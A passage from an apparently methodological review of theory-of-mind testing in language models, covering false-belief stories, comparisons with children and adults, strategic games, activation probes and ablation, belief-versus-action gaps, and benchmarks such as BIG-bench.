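Published counts also let readers check that a p-value belongs to the right comparison. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) tested whether models solve more reasoning problems when several copies work together. They report a significant gain for a model called Mixtral, with a p-value of 0.014. Mixtral solved 6 of 15 problems alone and 8 of 15 as a team, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.72 for that difference. The test gives 0.014 for a different comparison, between the team's 8 and the single problem that a simple rule-based program solved. Steele and Katz warn that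 p-values from so few trials are only indicative.

If a tester makes many comparisons, about one in 20 will have a p-value below 0.05 even if nothing has changed. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that some claims of emergence arose this way. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations, although they give the figure as a million. A tester should therefore choose the main comparison before seeing any scores.

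Adding more items helps most in checking that a rise is real. If two versions really solve 5% and 20% of tasks, a tester needs about 75 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an unpaired test. On Shapira and colleagues' 183 questions, text-davinci-002 scored 76% and text-davinci-003 scored 79%. Detecting a difference that small would take about 3,000 questions.

Splitting the tasks into single answers does not provide this many items, because answers about the same story tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is ρ, then n tasks with k answers each are worth about

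nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, the 640 answers in Kosinski's final battery would be worth about 116. To gain much more information, a tester has to write new stories.

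## Decide what a pass shows

Even if a version passes new stories with good controls, and its lead is too large to be luck, the tester still has to decide what the score means. Kosinski compared models with children, and over successive editions of his paper, his rating of text-davinci-003 fell from the level of nine-year-olds to below that of three-year-olds.

### Comparisons with children

| Edition | Score of text-davinci-003 | Source of the children's scores | Level Kosinski gave |
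|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 93% | One article from 2012 | Nine-year-olds |
| March 2023 | 90% | Different data | Seven-year-olds |
| Final battery | 20% | An analysis of 178 studies | Below three-year-olds |

The fall from nine to seven came mainly from a change in the reference data. In the February preprint, Kosinski cited data in which five-year-olds solved 43% of false-belief tasks. In March, he equated a score of about 40% with the performance of children aged three and a half. The later fall came mainly from the revised stories and the true-belief controls.

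An analysis of 178 studies is a much better source than a single article, but the comparison with children is still unfair because they usually take a shorter test, with a question or two about a belief and perhaps one about the facts. Kosinski required 16 correct answers to pass a task. If text-davinci-003's errors were independent, its 20% pass rate would mean that it answered about 90% of individual questions correctly, and it would pass a test with one factual question and one belief question about 82% of the time. That estimate is rough, and the shorter test would also pass a model that treats every character as mistaken. Still, the same answers could put the model below three-year-olds or well above them, depending on how many correct answers a pass requires.

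To say what age of child a model matches, researchers would have to give children the same 16 prompts. This would be difficult with three-year-olds, because few would sit through eight versions of a story about popcorn.

The age at which children pass also depends on the procedure. Psychologists long agreed that children pass standard false-belief tests from about the age of four. In simplified tests that record where a child looks, children have appeared to pass at 15 months, though critics dispute what these results show. But *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) found that children of seven and eight got less than half of the available marks on a Sally-Anne story.

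### The same tests for children and models

Van Duijn and colleagues tested 11 language models and 73 children at two schools in the Netherlands, and made the questions for the two groups as similar as they could.

| Test | Children | What the test-taker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne | 37 aged 7–8 | Say where Sally will look for her ball, and why |
| Second-order Sally-Anne | The same 37 | Say where Sally thinks Anne went to buy ice cream, and why |
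| Strange Stories | The same 37 | Say whether a character's remark is true, and why the character made it |
| Imposing Memory | 36 aged 9–10 | Judge statements about who thinks what, and about plain facts |

In one of the seven Strange Stories, a girl who hoped for a rabbit unwraps a pile of books and says she is happy with them. The test-taker has to see that she is sparing her parents' feelings.

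In all the tests except Imposing Memory, a correct answer earned one point and two raters gave up to two more for the explanation, so a child who named the right box but couldn't explain the choice got only a third of the points. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged 0.45 on the simple Sally-Anne story and 0.225 on the second-order one. They also had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers. Language models read and write easily, so these scores are a low bar for them.

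Even so, most of the 11 models scored below the children overall. GPT-4 scored well above both the children and the other models. Text-davinci-003 did poorly on the Sally-Anne stories but clearly beat the children on all but the easiest of the Strange Stories, so its results don't match any single age. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-003 did worse than in Kosinski's study because they asked open questions, whereas he had it complete sentences.

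Some of the comparisons with children are less fair than they look. BLOOM, davinci and a LLaMA model, none of which had instruction tuning, beat the children on the simple Sally-Anne story. But these models' answers often went off topic, so the researchers inserted the correct answer before asking for the explanation, which was worth two thirds of the marks. The children had to explain their own answers, right or wrong.

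Van Duijn and colleagues also rewrote the Sally-Anne and Strange Stories items, once with new names and objects and once as entirely new situations. The changes hardly affected the larger tuned models on the Strange Stories. On the second-order Sally-Anne test, however, even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell well below the children when the situations were entirely new. The researchers attribute this difference to books and internet forums being full of irony, jokes and white lies, while the Sally-Anne test depends more on reasoning about a physical situation. If that is right, a model's success with white lies is weak evidence of how it will do with hidden objects, even though psychologists use both to test theory of mind.

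They also suggest that instruction tuning helps because it rewards cooperative communication, much as adults reward it in children. The evidence for this is weak, because the tuned and untuned models received different prompts and differed in other ways. Trott and colleagues later found no detectable effect of instruction tuning.

### Comparisons with adults

The best-known comparison with adults is a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, which gave GPT-4 and people a range of established tests. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 did as well as people or better with indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. Keller and Eisenmann add that it understood irony better than people did. They also report the main criticism, that the tests had already been published and GPT-4 had probably seen many of them in training.

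In a 2024 study that Keller and Eisenmann also describe, Chen and colleagues wrote new questions from scratch. GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. Because the two studies used different questions, the gap doesn't measure how much contamination helped, but it does fit the suspicion that it helped somewhat.

*Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) goes further and lists the idea that machine-learned systems have a theory of mind as one of four misconceptions. It attributes their passes on traditional tests mostly to training data that contained those tests, so the systems only had to recognise the task. This is too strong as a general account, because GPT-4 could not have solved 75% of Kosinski's final tasks from memorised stories alone.

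In Strachan and colleagues' study, people also made mistakes on the altered stories, but the models did worse. Reporting only the drop in the models' scores would exaggerate the difference between models and people, while reporting only that people also make mistakes would hide it.

A model can also do better than people. Street and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 beat adults on sixth-order questions, which nest six levels of who thinks what about whom. People probably lose track at that depth. GPT-4's higher score shows that it can handle such sentences, but it is also a reason to doubt that the model handles them the way people do.

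### Games in place of stories

In a game, a player has to use predictions about an opponent, and researchers can study a long series of choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models in two games. The paper uses "mentalization" to mean inferring what others believe and intend, and using those inferences to guide one's own choices.

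In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. At the same time, the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player, though the human players believed it was another person. Some models received a plain prompt, and others had to predict the employer's move first and choose based on that prediction.

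| Player | Average points per round, plain prompt | Average points per round, prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, did not differ significantly from people. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both earned far more than with the plain prompt. With that prompt, DeepSeek had worked in only 1.4% of rounds, a habit that an adaptive employer can easily exploit. When it had to predict first, it worked in about 40%. Groups of players that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more. Much of the gain may therefore have come from becoming less predictable rather than from thinking about the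 employer.

Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical rules to each group's moves to try to infer the reasoning behind the choices. Under the simplest learning rule, a player repeats moves that have been rewarded. Under a more advanced rule, the player predicts the employer's next move from the employer's past moves. Under the most advanced, called influence play, the player also considers how their own moves will affect what the employer does next. Influence play fitted the moves of both people and GPT-5 better than the other rules did.

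That is better evidence about how a player reasons than a total score, but a rule can fit best simply because the alternatives are worse. Influence play was also the best fit for Gemini when Gemini predicted first, even though its predictions were less accurate than chance. When the researchers simulated GPT-5 with the fitted rule, the simulation changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 itself, so the rule evidently doesn't capture everything about how GPT-5 plays.

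The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters replacing the usual names because models have habitual responses to those words. The opponents were three programs, each reasoning at a different depth. GPT-5 did better than people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's results got slightly worse and GPT-5's improved. A rule in which the player keeps revising an estimate of the opponent's depth best fitted people's choices, while a different rule best fitted GPT-5's. GPT-5 might therefore reason differently from people, but the evidence is thin, because the rule that best fitted people fitted GPT-5 equally well before the researchers penalized complexity.

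People also played under a handicap, since they had at most three seconds for each move and saw the result for one second, whereas the models' prompts included a record of earlier moves. The large number of runs doesn't make up for that handicap. Runs of one model with one prompt also behave much alike, so hundreds of them measure that model precisely but are weak evidence about other models. Sohail and colleagues collected the model data between August and October 2025, and newer models have appeared since.

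### Kosinski's dilemma

Kosinski conceded in February that if the model passed by using some unknown pattern in language, people might pass the same way, which would cast doubt on the tests. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman presents this as a dilemma in which we must either accept the tests and grant the model theory of mind, or deny it theory of mind and lose confidence in the tests.

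He first answered that text-davinci-003 did not really pass, since it failed his altered stories. But he expected later models to pass those too, so he also argued that a test can be valid for people and still tell us little about a machine, because we know other things about people. Children learn from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model reads, and we have reason to think that they are built differently from the model.

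Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the point precise:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | theory of mind) / P(pass | no theory of mind)

Suppose that 90% of test-takers with theory of mind pass. Among those without it, suppose that 5% of children pass by luck and 60% of language models pass because they were trained on so many similar stories. If the odds start even, passing the same test raises the probability of theory of mind to 95% for a child but only 60% for a model. These figures are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but new stories and true-belief controls are useful because they lower the pass rate of models without theory of mind.

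Van Duijn and colleagues give another reason to treat people and models differently. Psychologists trust short tests of theory of mind partly because people's scores correlate with a range of social abilities in daily life. Researchers have only begun to study whether the same is true of models.

Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show a way out of the dilemma. An experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and shows it a mirror. If the animal touches its forehead, it seems to recognise itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we wouldn't have to conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

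The robot is an easy case because we know how the engineer built it. A language model is harder to judge because nobody wrote a rule that produces its answers. If we reject every pass because a machine produced it, the test is pointless. Ullman doesn't do this. He thinks engineers could in principle reproduce any human mental ability in a computer, and he asks for evidence about the process behind the answers.

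In his published article, Kosinski replies to such doubts with a philosophical argument. John Searle's Chinese Room argument imagines a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only follows instructions, doesn't understand language. Kosinski agrees that there is no understanding in the room, but thinks the room resembles a single neuron more than a brain. He imagines replacing every neuron of a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator does exactly what the neuron did. He argues that the whole replica would understand Chinese and have theory of mind, though none of the operators would. He concludes that theory of mind must appear somewhere between a single such neuron, which has none, and the full replica.

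If one accepts the replica, this is a good argument that a network of simple parts can have theory of mind. The argument doesn't show that GPT-4 has it, and Kosinski leaves that question to the reader. The replica has theory of mind because it copies everything the brain does, step by step, while a language model that passes 40 tasks has copied only some of the results.

He adds, following Alan Turing, that the difference between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it hardly matters in practice. That would be true if the behaviour matched in every case, but two processes that give the same answers on the standard stories can give different answers on others. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 handled ordinary false beliefs almost perfectly but failed every transfer story with transparent containers.

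### Same answers or same computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "having" theory of mind. They describe the ability as a mapping from what someone does, A, to the mental states behind it, M. A person computes M = f(A), and a model computes M′ = f′(A). A researcher can ask whether the model gives the same answers as a person (M′ = M) or whether it computes them the same way (f′ = f). Most studies that credit models with theory of mind have compared the answers, while most that deny it have tried to compare the computations, so both can be right about the same model.

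| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model gives the answers people give | Similar scores and similar mistakes on the same items |
| The model uses the computation people use | Similar results on unfamiliar items, and a matching mechanism inside the network |
| That computation works like a theory | Signs that the mechanism predicts actions from beliefs and desires, and reasons backwards from actions to beliefs |

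Each claim includes the one above it, so a score on a false-belief test supports at most the first claim, and only for the kinds of story in the test.

One response is to test more kinds of behaviour, as Jones and colleagues do with EPITOME, a collection of theory-of-mind experiments for comparing models with people. Hu and colleagues consider such collections useful but limited, because nobody could list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They prefer tests that keep the same principle but change the situation. With the AGENT benchmark, for example, researchers can train a model on scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. They can then test it on scenes in which a figure goes through a hole in a barrier, where a model that has learned only about bridges will fail.

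Psychologists don't agree on what people compute, which makes it difficult to ask for the same computation from a model. The three accounts given at the beginning (a theory, imagining oneself in the other's place, and direct perception) would each set a different target. The demand may also be too strict. A model could accurately track what each character has seen by a method that no person uses, and for many purposes that would be enough. A more modest question is whether the model represents what a character believes separately from what is true, and whether it uses that representation to answer.

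### Reading beliefs from inside a model

Researchers can investigate this question if they have the model's parameters. As the model processes a story, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the model tracks John's belief, some pattern in those numbers should differ between a story in which he sees the cat move and one in which he doesn't.

To look for the pattern, a researcher writes many pairs of such stories and records the activations at the same point in each, such as the last word before the answer. The researcher then fits a simple classifier, called a probe:

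p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, p is the estimated probability that John's belief is false, and w and b are numbers the researcher adjusts until the probe labels the practice stories correctly. The language model does not change. The researcher then tries the probe on stories it was not fitted to. If it labels them much better than chance, the activations contain information that distinguishes true beliefs from false ones.

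In 2023, Jamali and colleagues gave a model stories written for experiments that recorded single neurons in people, and found that the model's activations carried information about whether a belief was true or false. Kosinski cites this as evidence that others' beliefs can be decoded accurately from a language model. Hu and colleagues call it suggestive, which seems more accurate.

The probe may have found something simpler than a false belief. In most false-belief stories somebody leaves the room, so a probe that detects "leaves the room" will look like one that detects a false belief. A researcher can check this with stories in which somebody leaves but has no false belief, for instance when John leaves but Mark phones to tell him where the cat is. If the probe still indicates a false belief, it was detecting John's departure.

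Even a good probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Activations contain a lot of information about a text, and the probe may pick out a pattern that plays no part in producing the answer. To find out whether the model uses that pattern, the researcher has to interfere with the network.

### Disabling parts of a model

The simplest intervention is to disable part of the model and test it again. The researcher first records the model's scores on false-belief stories, true-belief controls and factual questions, then chooses which units to disable, perhaps those whose activations the probe relied on most. The researcher replaces each unit's output with its average over many unrelated texts, so that it no longer carries information about the story, and repeats all three tests. For comparison, the researcher then does the same with an equal number of other units, chosen at random.

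Suppose the results are as follows:

| Condition | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| Random units disabled | 89% | 60% | 94% |
| Chosen units disabled | 50% | 100% | 94% |

These units only make the model more inclined to say that a character is mistaken. Disabling them lowered the false-belief score by 40 points and raised the true-belief score by the same amount, so the measure D, the sum of the two scores minus 1, stayed at 0.5. A researcher who ran only the false-belief stories would wrongly conclude that the units hold the model's theory of mind, because disabling random units lowered that score by just one point and the factual questions show that the model can still follow the story.

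If both belief scores had fallen while the factual score stayed the same, there would be more reason to think the units track beliefs. But they could still do something more general that belief questions require, such as linking each person to the right event. Hard questions about who did what, with no beliefs involved, would help distinguish these two explanations.

Transplanting activations is a more precise method. The researcher runs the model on the story in which John watches Mark move the cat, saves the activations of the chosen units, and inserts them when running it on the story in which John is away. If the model now answers "box" instead of "basket", those units help determine its answer about John. If its answer also changes for a third character, who was away in both stories, the transplant has moved information about the cat rather than about what John knows.

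## Test whether the model uses what it infers about others

Transplanting activations can show whether a model uses what it infers about a character, but this requires the model's parameters. With a closed model, the tester can instead set a task that depends on the character's belief and watch what the model does.

### One story, two tests

In *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) used about 500 ToMi stories to test models with both belief and action questions about the same situations. In one story, Owen leaves while a suit is in the cupboard, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. The belief question is where Owen will look for the suit. For the action question, the researchers added that both men plan to use the suit soon, and asked the model who would benefit most from being told where something is. The right answer is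 Owen, because Nathan already knows where the suit is.

| Test-taker | Belief question | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74% | 15% |
| PaLM 2, larger version | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| Guessing | 50% | 26% |
| People | 100% | 90% |

The 90% figure for people is strict because it counts only stories on which at least 19 of 20 raters agreed. GPT-4's 93% is far above the roughly 70% that Shapira and colleagues measured on ToMi, so the two groups must have selected or asked the questions differently. This difference does not affect the comparison between the columns.

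A model may also fail an action task for reasons unrelated to beliefs, so Zhou and colleagues added hints to the stories. Scores rose sharply when the hint was that Owen will look in the cupboard, but hardly at all when it was a background assumption, such as that both containers are in the same room. The models could evidently choose the right person when given the relevant belief, but they did not look for it without being asked. Telling GPT-4 to predict what would happen next, and then to consider how it could help, raised its score to 71%.

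These models are now out of date, but the distinction has shaped most later work. Matthew Riemer and colleagues based a position paper on it, "Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models". They call the ability to report or predict what others think and do "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to act well on it "functional" theory of mind. "Broken" is too strong a word for a test that only aims to find out whether a model can work out a belief, but it is fair when someone uses the score to predict how an assistant will treat people who are missing a fact.

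### SimpleToM: stating a belief and predicting behaviour

Yuling Gu and colleagues designed *SimpleToM* (2024) to test, within a single short story, whether a model that infers what a person knows also uses that inference. Suppose that a carton of milk in a shop has gone sour, and Ana, who cannot tell, puts it in her basket. A tester can ask three questions of the kind SimpleToM uses. Does Ana know that the milk is sour? Will she pay for it or complain about it? If she pays, was that reasonable? Someone who keeps in mind what Ana knows will answer that she doesn't know, will pay, and acted reasonably. Gu and colleagues found that leading models of the time generally did well on the first question but often failed to apply the answer to the other two.

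Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, define the gap as

Δ = accuracy on mental-state questions − accuracy on behaviour and judgement questions

and measured it in three fairly small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly, 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about judgement, a gap of 71.9 points. Its average over all three is 51.5%. Each question has two possible answers, so a reader who saw only the average would think the model was guessing.

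Llama did much worse than guessing on two of the three questions. A model that knew what Ana believed but couldn't use that knowledge should score around 50%. Llama scored 29%, so it must usually have picked the wrong behaviour, as if Ana knew what the reader knows. The child who says that Natalie will look in box B makes the same mistake, but Llama makes it just after correctly identifying what Ana believes. GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got only 3.1% of the judgement questions right.

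Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Briefly training it on an answered question from a related story, as well as giving it the reminder, raised the score to 69.7%. Saxena and colleagues think this supports the view that the model has relevant social knowledge but fails to apply it, though they accept that it doesn't prove the model had the knowledge beforehand. Another of their results is a reason for caution, because putting the answered question in the prompt, with no training, raised the behaviour score to 66% but lowered the judgement score from 26.2% to 14%. If the example had taught Llama to reason from what the character knows, both scores should have risen.

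### Choosing the same word without talking

A Schelling point is the choice people make when they have to agree without communicating, because each expects the other to find it obvious. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a game called EAST. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they pick the same word, and which word is the obvious choice depends on what each copy knows.

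In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon knows of no tailor |
| Neither player | bicycle | It is the only word that fits neither profession |

A trial of the middle condition goes as follows.

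1. The tailor's prompt says that the other player is a surgeon, that the surgeon does not know who the tailor is, and that the surgeon knows the tailor has this information. The surgeon's prompt says that the other player is unknown but knows exactly who the surgeon is.

2. The tailor has to see that "fabric" and "stitches" are poor choices. The surgeon doesn't know that a tailor is playing and so has no reason to think of sewing. That leaves "scalpel".

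3. The surgeon has to see that a partner who knows about the surgeon, and knows that the surgeon is in the dark, will choose the surgeon's word. That is also "scalpel".

4. Each player returns one word. If both return "scalpel", the trial counts as a success. If both return "stitches", they have matched, but Rocca and colleagues record this separately as accidental. If the words differ, the trial is a failure.

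One model in the tailor's role chose "stitches" in this condition on the grounds that the word suits both tailoring and surgery, without considering what the surgeon knew. That trial fails if the surgeon answers "scalpel".

Two players who picked at random would match in 25% of trials and would match on the expected word in about 6%. The conditions also control for each other. The tailor's prompt differs between the first two rows of the table only in its description of the surgeon's knowledge, and the surgeon's prompt differs between the last two rows only in its description of the partner's knowledge. A model that always picks the word shared by both professions will pass in the first row and fail in the second.

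Rocca and colleagues had each of 14 models play 90 games, covering ten scenarios in three conditions with three prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models succeeded in only 20 to 30% of games when only one player knew the other's profession, usually because that player didn't account for what the other didn't know.

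The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less certain than it looks. The same model generated the scenarios, so the words may fit its own associations especially well. It also judged the players' written reasoning, and it played against a copy of itself, which shares its tendencies. There were only ten scenarios, and two were nearly the same because both paired a tailor with a surgeon. No people have played the game yet, so nobody knows how many would choose "bicycle".

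### Giving a character a false belief

Slater and colleagues, whose comparison of answering with acting appears above, reverse the false-belief story by giving the model a list of goals and having it choose the actions that achieve them. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, while she believes the laptop is in the break room. One solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and take the laptop to reception while she is away. A program records what each character has seen and checks every goal at the end.

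Forty people recruited online did the same tasks by dragging pictures between rooms. They achieved 55% of the false-belief goals, compared with 80% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and all the models did better when the goals involved only true beliefs, because those goals did not require hiding anything from anyone.

The 55% probably understates what people can do. Participants did worse than expected in a pilot with a text-only version, and the researchers suspected that the unfamiliar interface was the cause. Even in the final version, participants had to keep up to three sets of goals in mind and had one attempt at each task. GPT-5's lead may therefore come partly from being better at keeping track of long lists.

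Slater and colleagues also report that the models' results varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a wedding reception, than people's did. They suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words. The evidence for this is weak in GPT-5's case. Its false-belief pass rate had a variance of 0.0017 across the five settings, and with 88 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce about that much.

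A model can pass many of these tasks by working backwards from the standard story, which means showing a person the object, sending the person away and then moving the object. Goals about what one character thinks another believes are harder to meet this way. The characters also do whatever the model tells them, which makes the tasks easier than deceiving or informing a real person.

### Agents in a shared house

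In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), language models control two or more agents in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information, and can send a limited number of messages. In one task, only one agent knows which table the team needs. It sends its first message to an agent it cannot reach, and then sends irrelevant information to the partner it can reach.

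A team could also fail because the agents are bad at finding and carrying things. To rule this out, Juneja and colleagues first ran each task with all private information revealed to every agent, and discarded the task if the agents still failed. After each real run, in which the information stayed private, they asked the agents about one another's knowledge, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. They could then compare the agents' answers with their actions on the same task.

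The main finding is that on a hard set of tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three runs, although the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly. These two figures are not comparable, because the 45% is an average over single runs. On single runs, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks. If the models also had to answer a belief question correctly in all three runs, their average would be 16%. On this set, the models did better on the belief questions than on the tasks by either measure, but the gap is smaller than the one between 0% and 45%.

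On the standard set it disappears:

| Model, average over single runs | Standard: task completed | Standard: beliefs correct | Hard: task completed | Hard: beliefs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| All seven models | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

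On the standard set, the two Gemini models completed more tasks than they could answer belief questions about. This is partly explained by how the researchers made the tasks. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and current models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set and 80% of those used for the standard set. Choosing tasks because models fail them will widen the gap between completing tasks and answering belief questions. But it does not explain why the belief questions were so much easier on the hard set, so the two sets must also differ in other ways.

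The samples are also small. Juneja and colleagues describe sets of 150 tasks, but their percentages fit 40 tasks per set, each run three times. With 40 tasks, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

### Winning without a model of the other player

A model may succeed in a game by playing well, without inferring what the other player thinks. This may explain DeepSeek's gains in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game.

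In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) built a game to separate the two. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose 0 or 1. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's points are the reverse. A player who chooses at random averages zero against any opponent. The opponents are programs, so the researchers know the exact probability q that the opponent will choose 1 in the next round. For the more advanced programs, they also know b, the probability the opponent assigns to the model choosing 1. They can therefore score the model's winnings, its forecast of q and its report of b separately.

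The results support the objection. One model trained by reinforcement learning won 38 points per match as seeker and 33 as hider against a program that repeats a winning move and changes after a loss. It had made the right choice in more than 80% of rounds. Against a program that models how another player learns, it won about one point, and against GPT-5.4 it lost 9 as seeker and 17 as hider. The model had apparently learned to exploit the first program's simple habit.

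Winnings are also an imprecise measure of prediction. Suppose the opponent will choose 1 with probability 0.55, but a seeker estimates 0.95. The seeker picks 1, which is the best choice, but the forecast's squared error is (0.95 − 0.55)² = 0.16. Someone who always says 0.5 would have a squared error of only 0.0025.

GPT-5.4 did badly on the measure closest to theory of mind. When it had to infer from 24 recorded matches what the opponent expected of it, its mean squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. In a smaller test with six matches, Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of b with the true value. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it identified the best choice in 96% of decisions instead of 67%. The true values also led to better choices than the same values in shuffled order, so the content of the number mattered,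 not just its presence.

GPT-5.4 could therefore use a belief it was given but was poor at working one out. Llama, when tested on SimpleToM, could state a belief but seldom used it. Measuring one of these abilities therefore doesn't show whether a model has the other. The experiment also doesn't show how GPT-5.4 uses a supplied belief, because a simple rule could turn that belief into a choice.

Xie and colleagues recommend games in which a player who tracks beliefs would choose differently from one who only reacts to past moves. EAST partly meets this requirement, because each game lasts one round, which leaves no past moves to react to.

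### How the models of 2025 and 2026 stand

In 2025, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini were close to perfect on classic false-belief stories at high reasoning effort, but did much worse on true-belief ones.

Harder sets cover more of what psychologists mean by theory of mind. *CogToM* (2026), by Haibo Tong and colleagues, has more than 8,000 items in two languages and 46 kinds of task. The tasks cover false beliefs and other tests, such as recognising a faux pas, where someone gives offence without meaning to. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, and report large differences between models and fundamental differences between models and people.

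The most recent scores come from *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, posted in October 2026), which gave 12 models questions from nine existing tests. The table combines some of these scores with the best results from interaction.

| Test | Model | Date of study | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, 254 questions | GPT-5.6-Luna | October 2026 | 71% |
| CogToM, 2,154 questions | GPT-5.6-Luna | October 2026 | 82% |
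| SimpleToM, 891 questions | GPT-5.6-Luna | October 2026 | 50% |
| SimpleToM, 891 questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | October 2026 | 67% |
| Creating false beliefs | GPT-5 | June 2026 | 80% |
| EAST, one or both players informed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2026 | nearly 100% |
| EnactToM, standard tasks, single runs | Gemini-Flash | May 2026 | 43% |
| EnactToM, hard tasks, single runs | DeepSeek-v3.2 | May 2026 | 8% |

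In the October scores, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, averaged 71.6% over the nine tests and GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 70.9%. It is hard to believe that these averages accurately measure three years of progress. The generative models had to reply with the label of an answer, which may have lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score. The procedure clearly matters, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 65% on SimpleToM in this study and 51.5% in Saxena and colleagues' study, which used more of the questions and compared the probabilities of the answers. GPT-5.6-Luna's 50% on SimpleToM could mean that it was guessing, or that it recognised nearly every mental state but mostly failed to use it, as Llama did.

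None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The newest models they tested from the same companies are OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a year old.

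## Look for abilities that nobody set out to test

A false-belief test can only find an ability that somebody thought to look for. When Kosinski published his scores in February 2023, customers had been using text-davinci-002 for eleven months and text-davinci-003 for more than two. He found the rise in scores because he gave the models an old psychology test. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe this kind of trial and error as the usual way people learn what a new model can do. Trial and error also reveals odd failures, such as miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry".

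A tester can search more widely, or try to predict an ability before any model shows it.

| Method | Main cost | What the tester needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Broad collection of tasks | Time from hundreds of people to write and review tasks | Someone who thinks of each task |
| Automated search | About ten cents per task, plus human checking | A capable model to propose tasks |
| Fine-tuning weaker models | Dozens of short training runs per ability | A named ability, practice examples and the models' parameters |
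| Trends across public models | Test scores for 10 to 20 models or more | A test on which some weaker models already beat chance |

### Broad collections of tasks

BIG-bench, from 2022, is the best-known attempt to cover many abilities at once. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), written by one of its contributors, counts 204 tasks by 450 authors at 132 institutions. Anyone could submit a task, and reviewers judged it on ten criteria, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). The organisers also accepted very small tasks, so a specialist could contribute one without hiring people to write thousands of questions. They mainly tested models without fine-tuning and with few or no solved examples. An open call makes it more likely that someone will propose a test no AI company would have thought of, but a person still has to think of each task.

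With 204 tasks and many model sizes, it helps to have a number that picks out sudden improvements. BIG-bench's measure is called "breakthroughness". As Zhao and colleagues restate it, for scores y₁, y₂, … from the smallest model to the largest,

B = ±(max y − min y) / √median((yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

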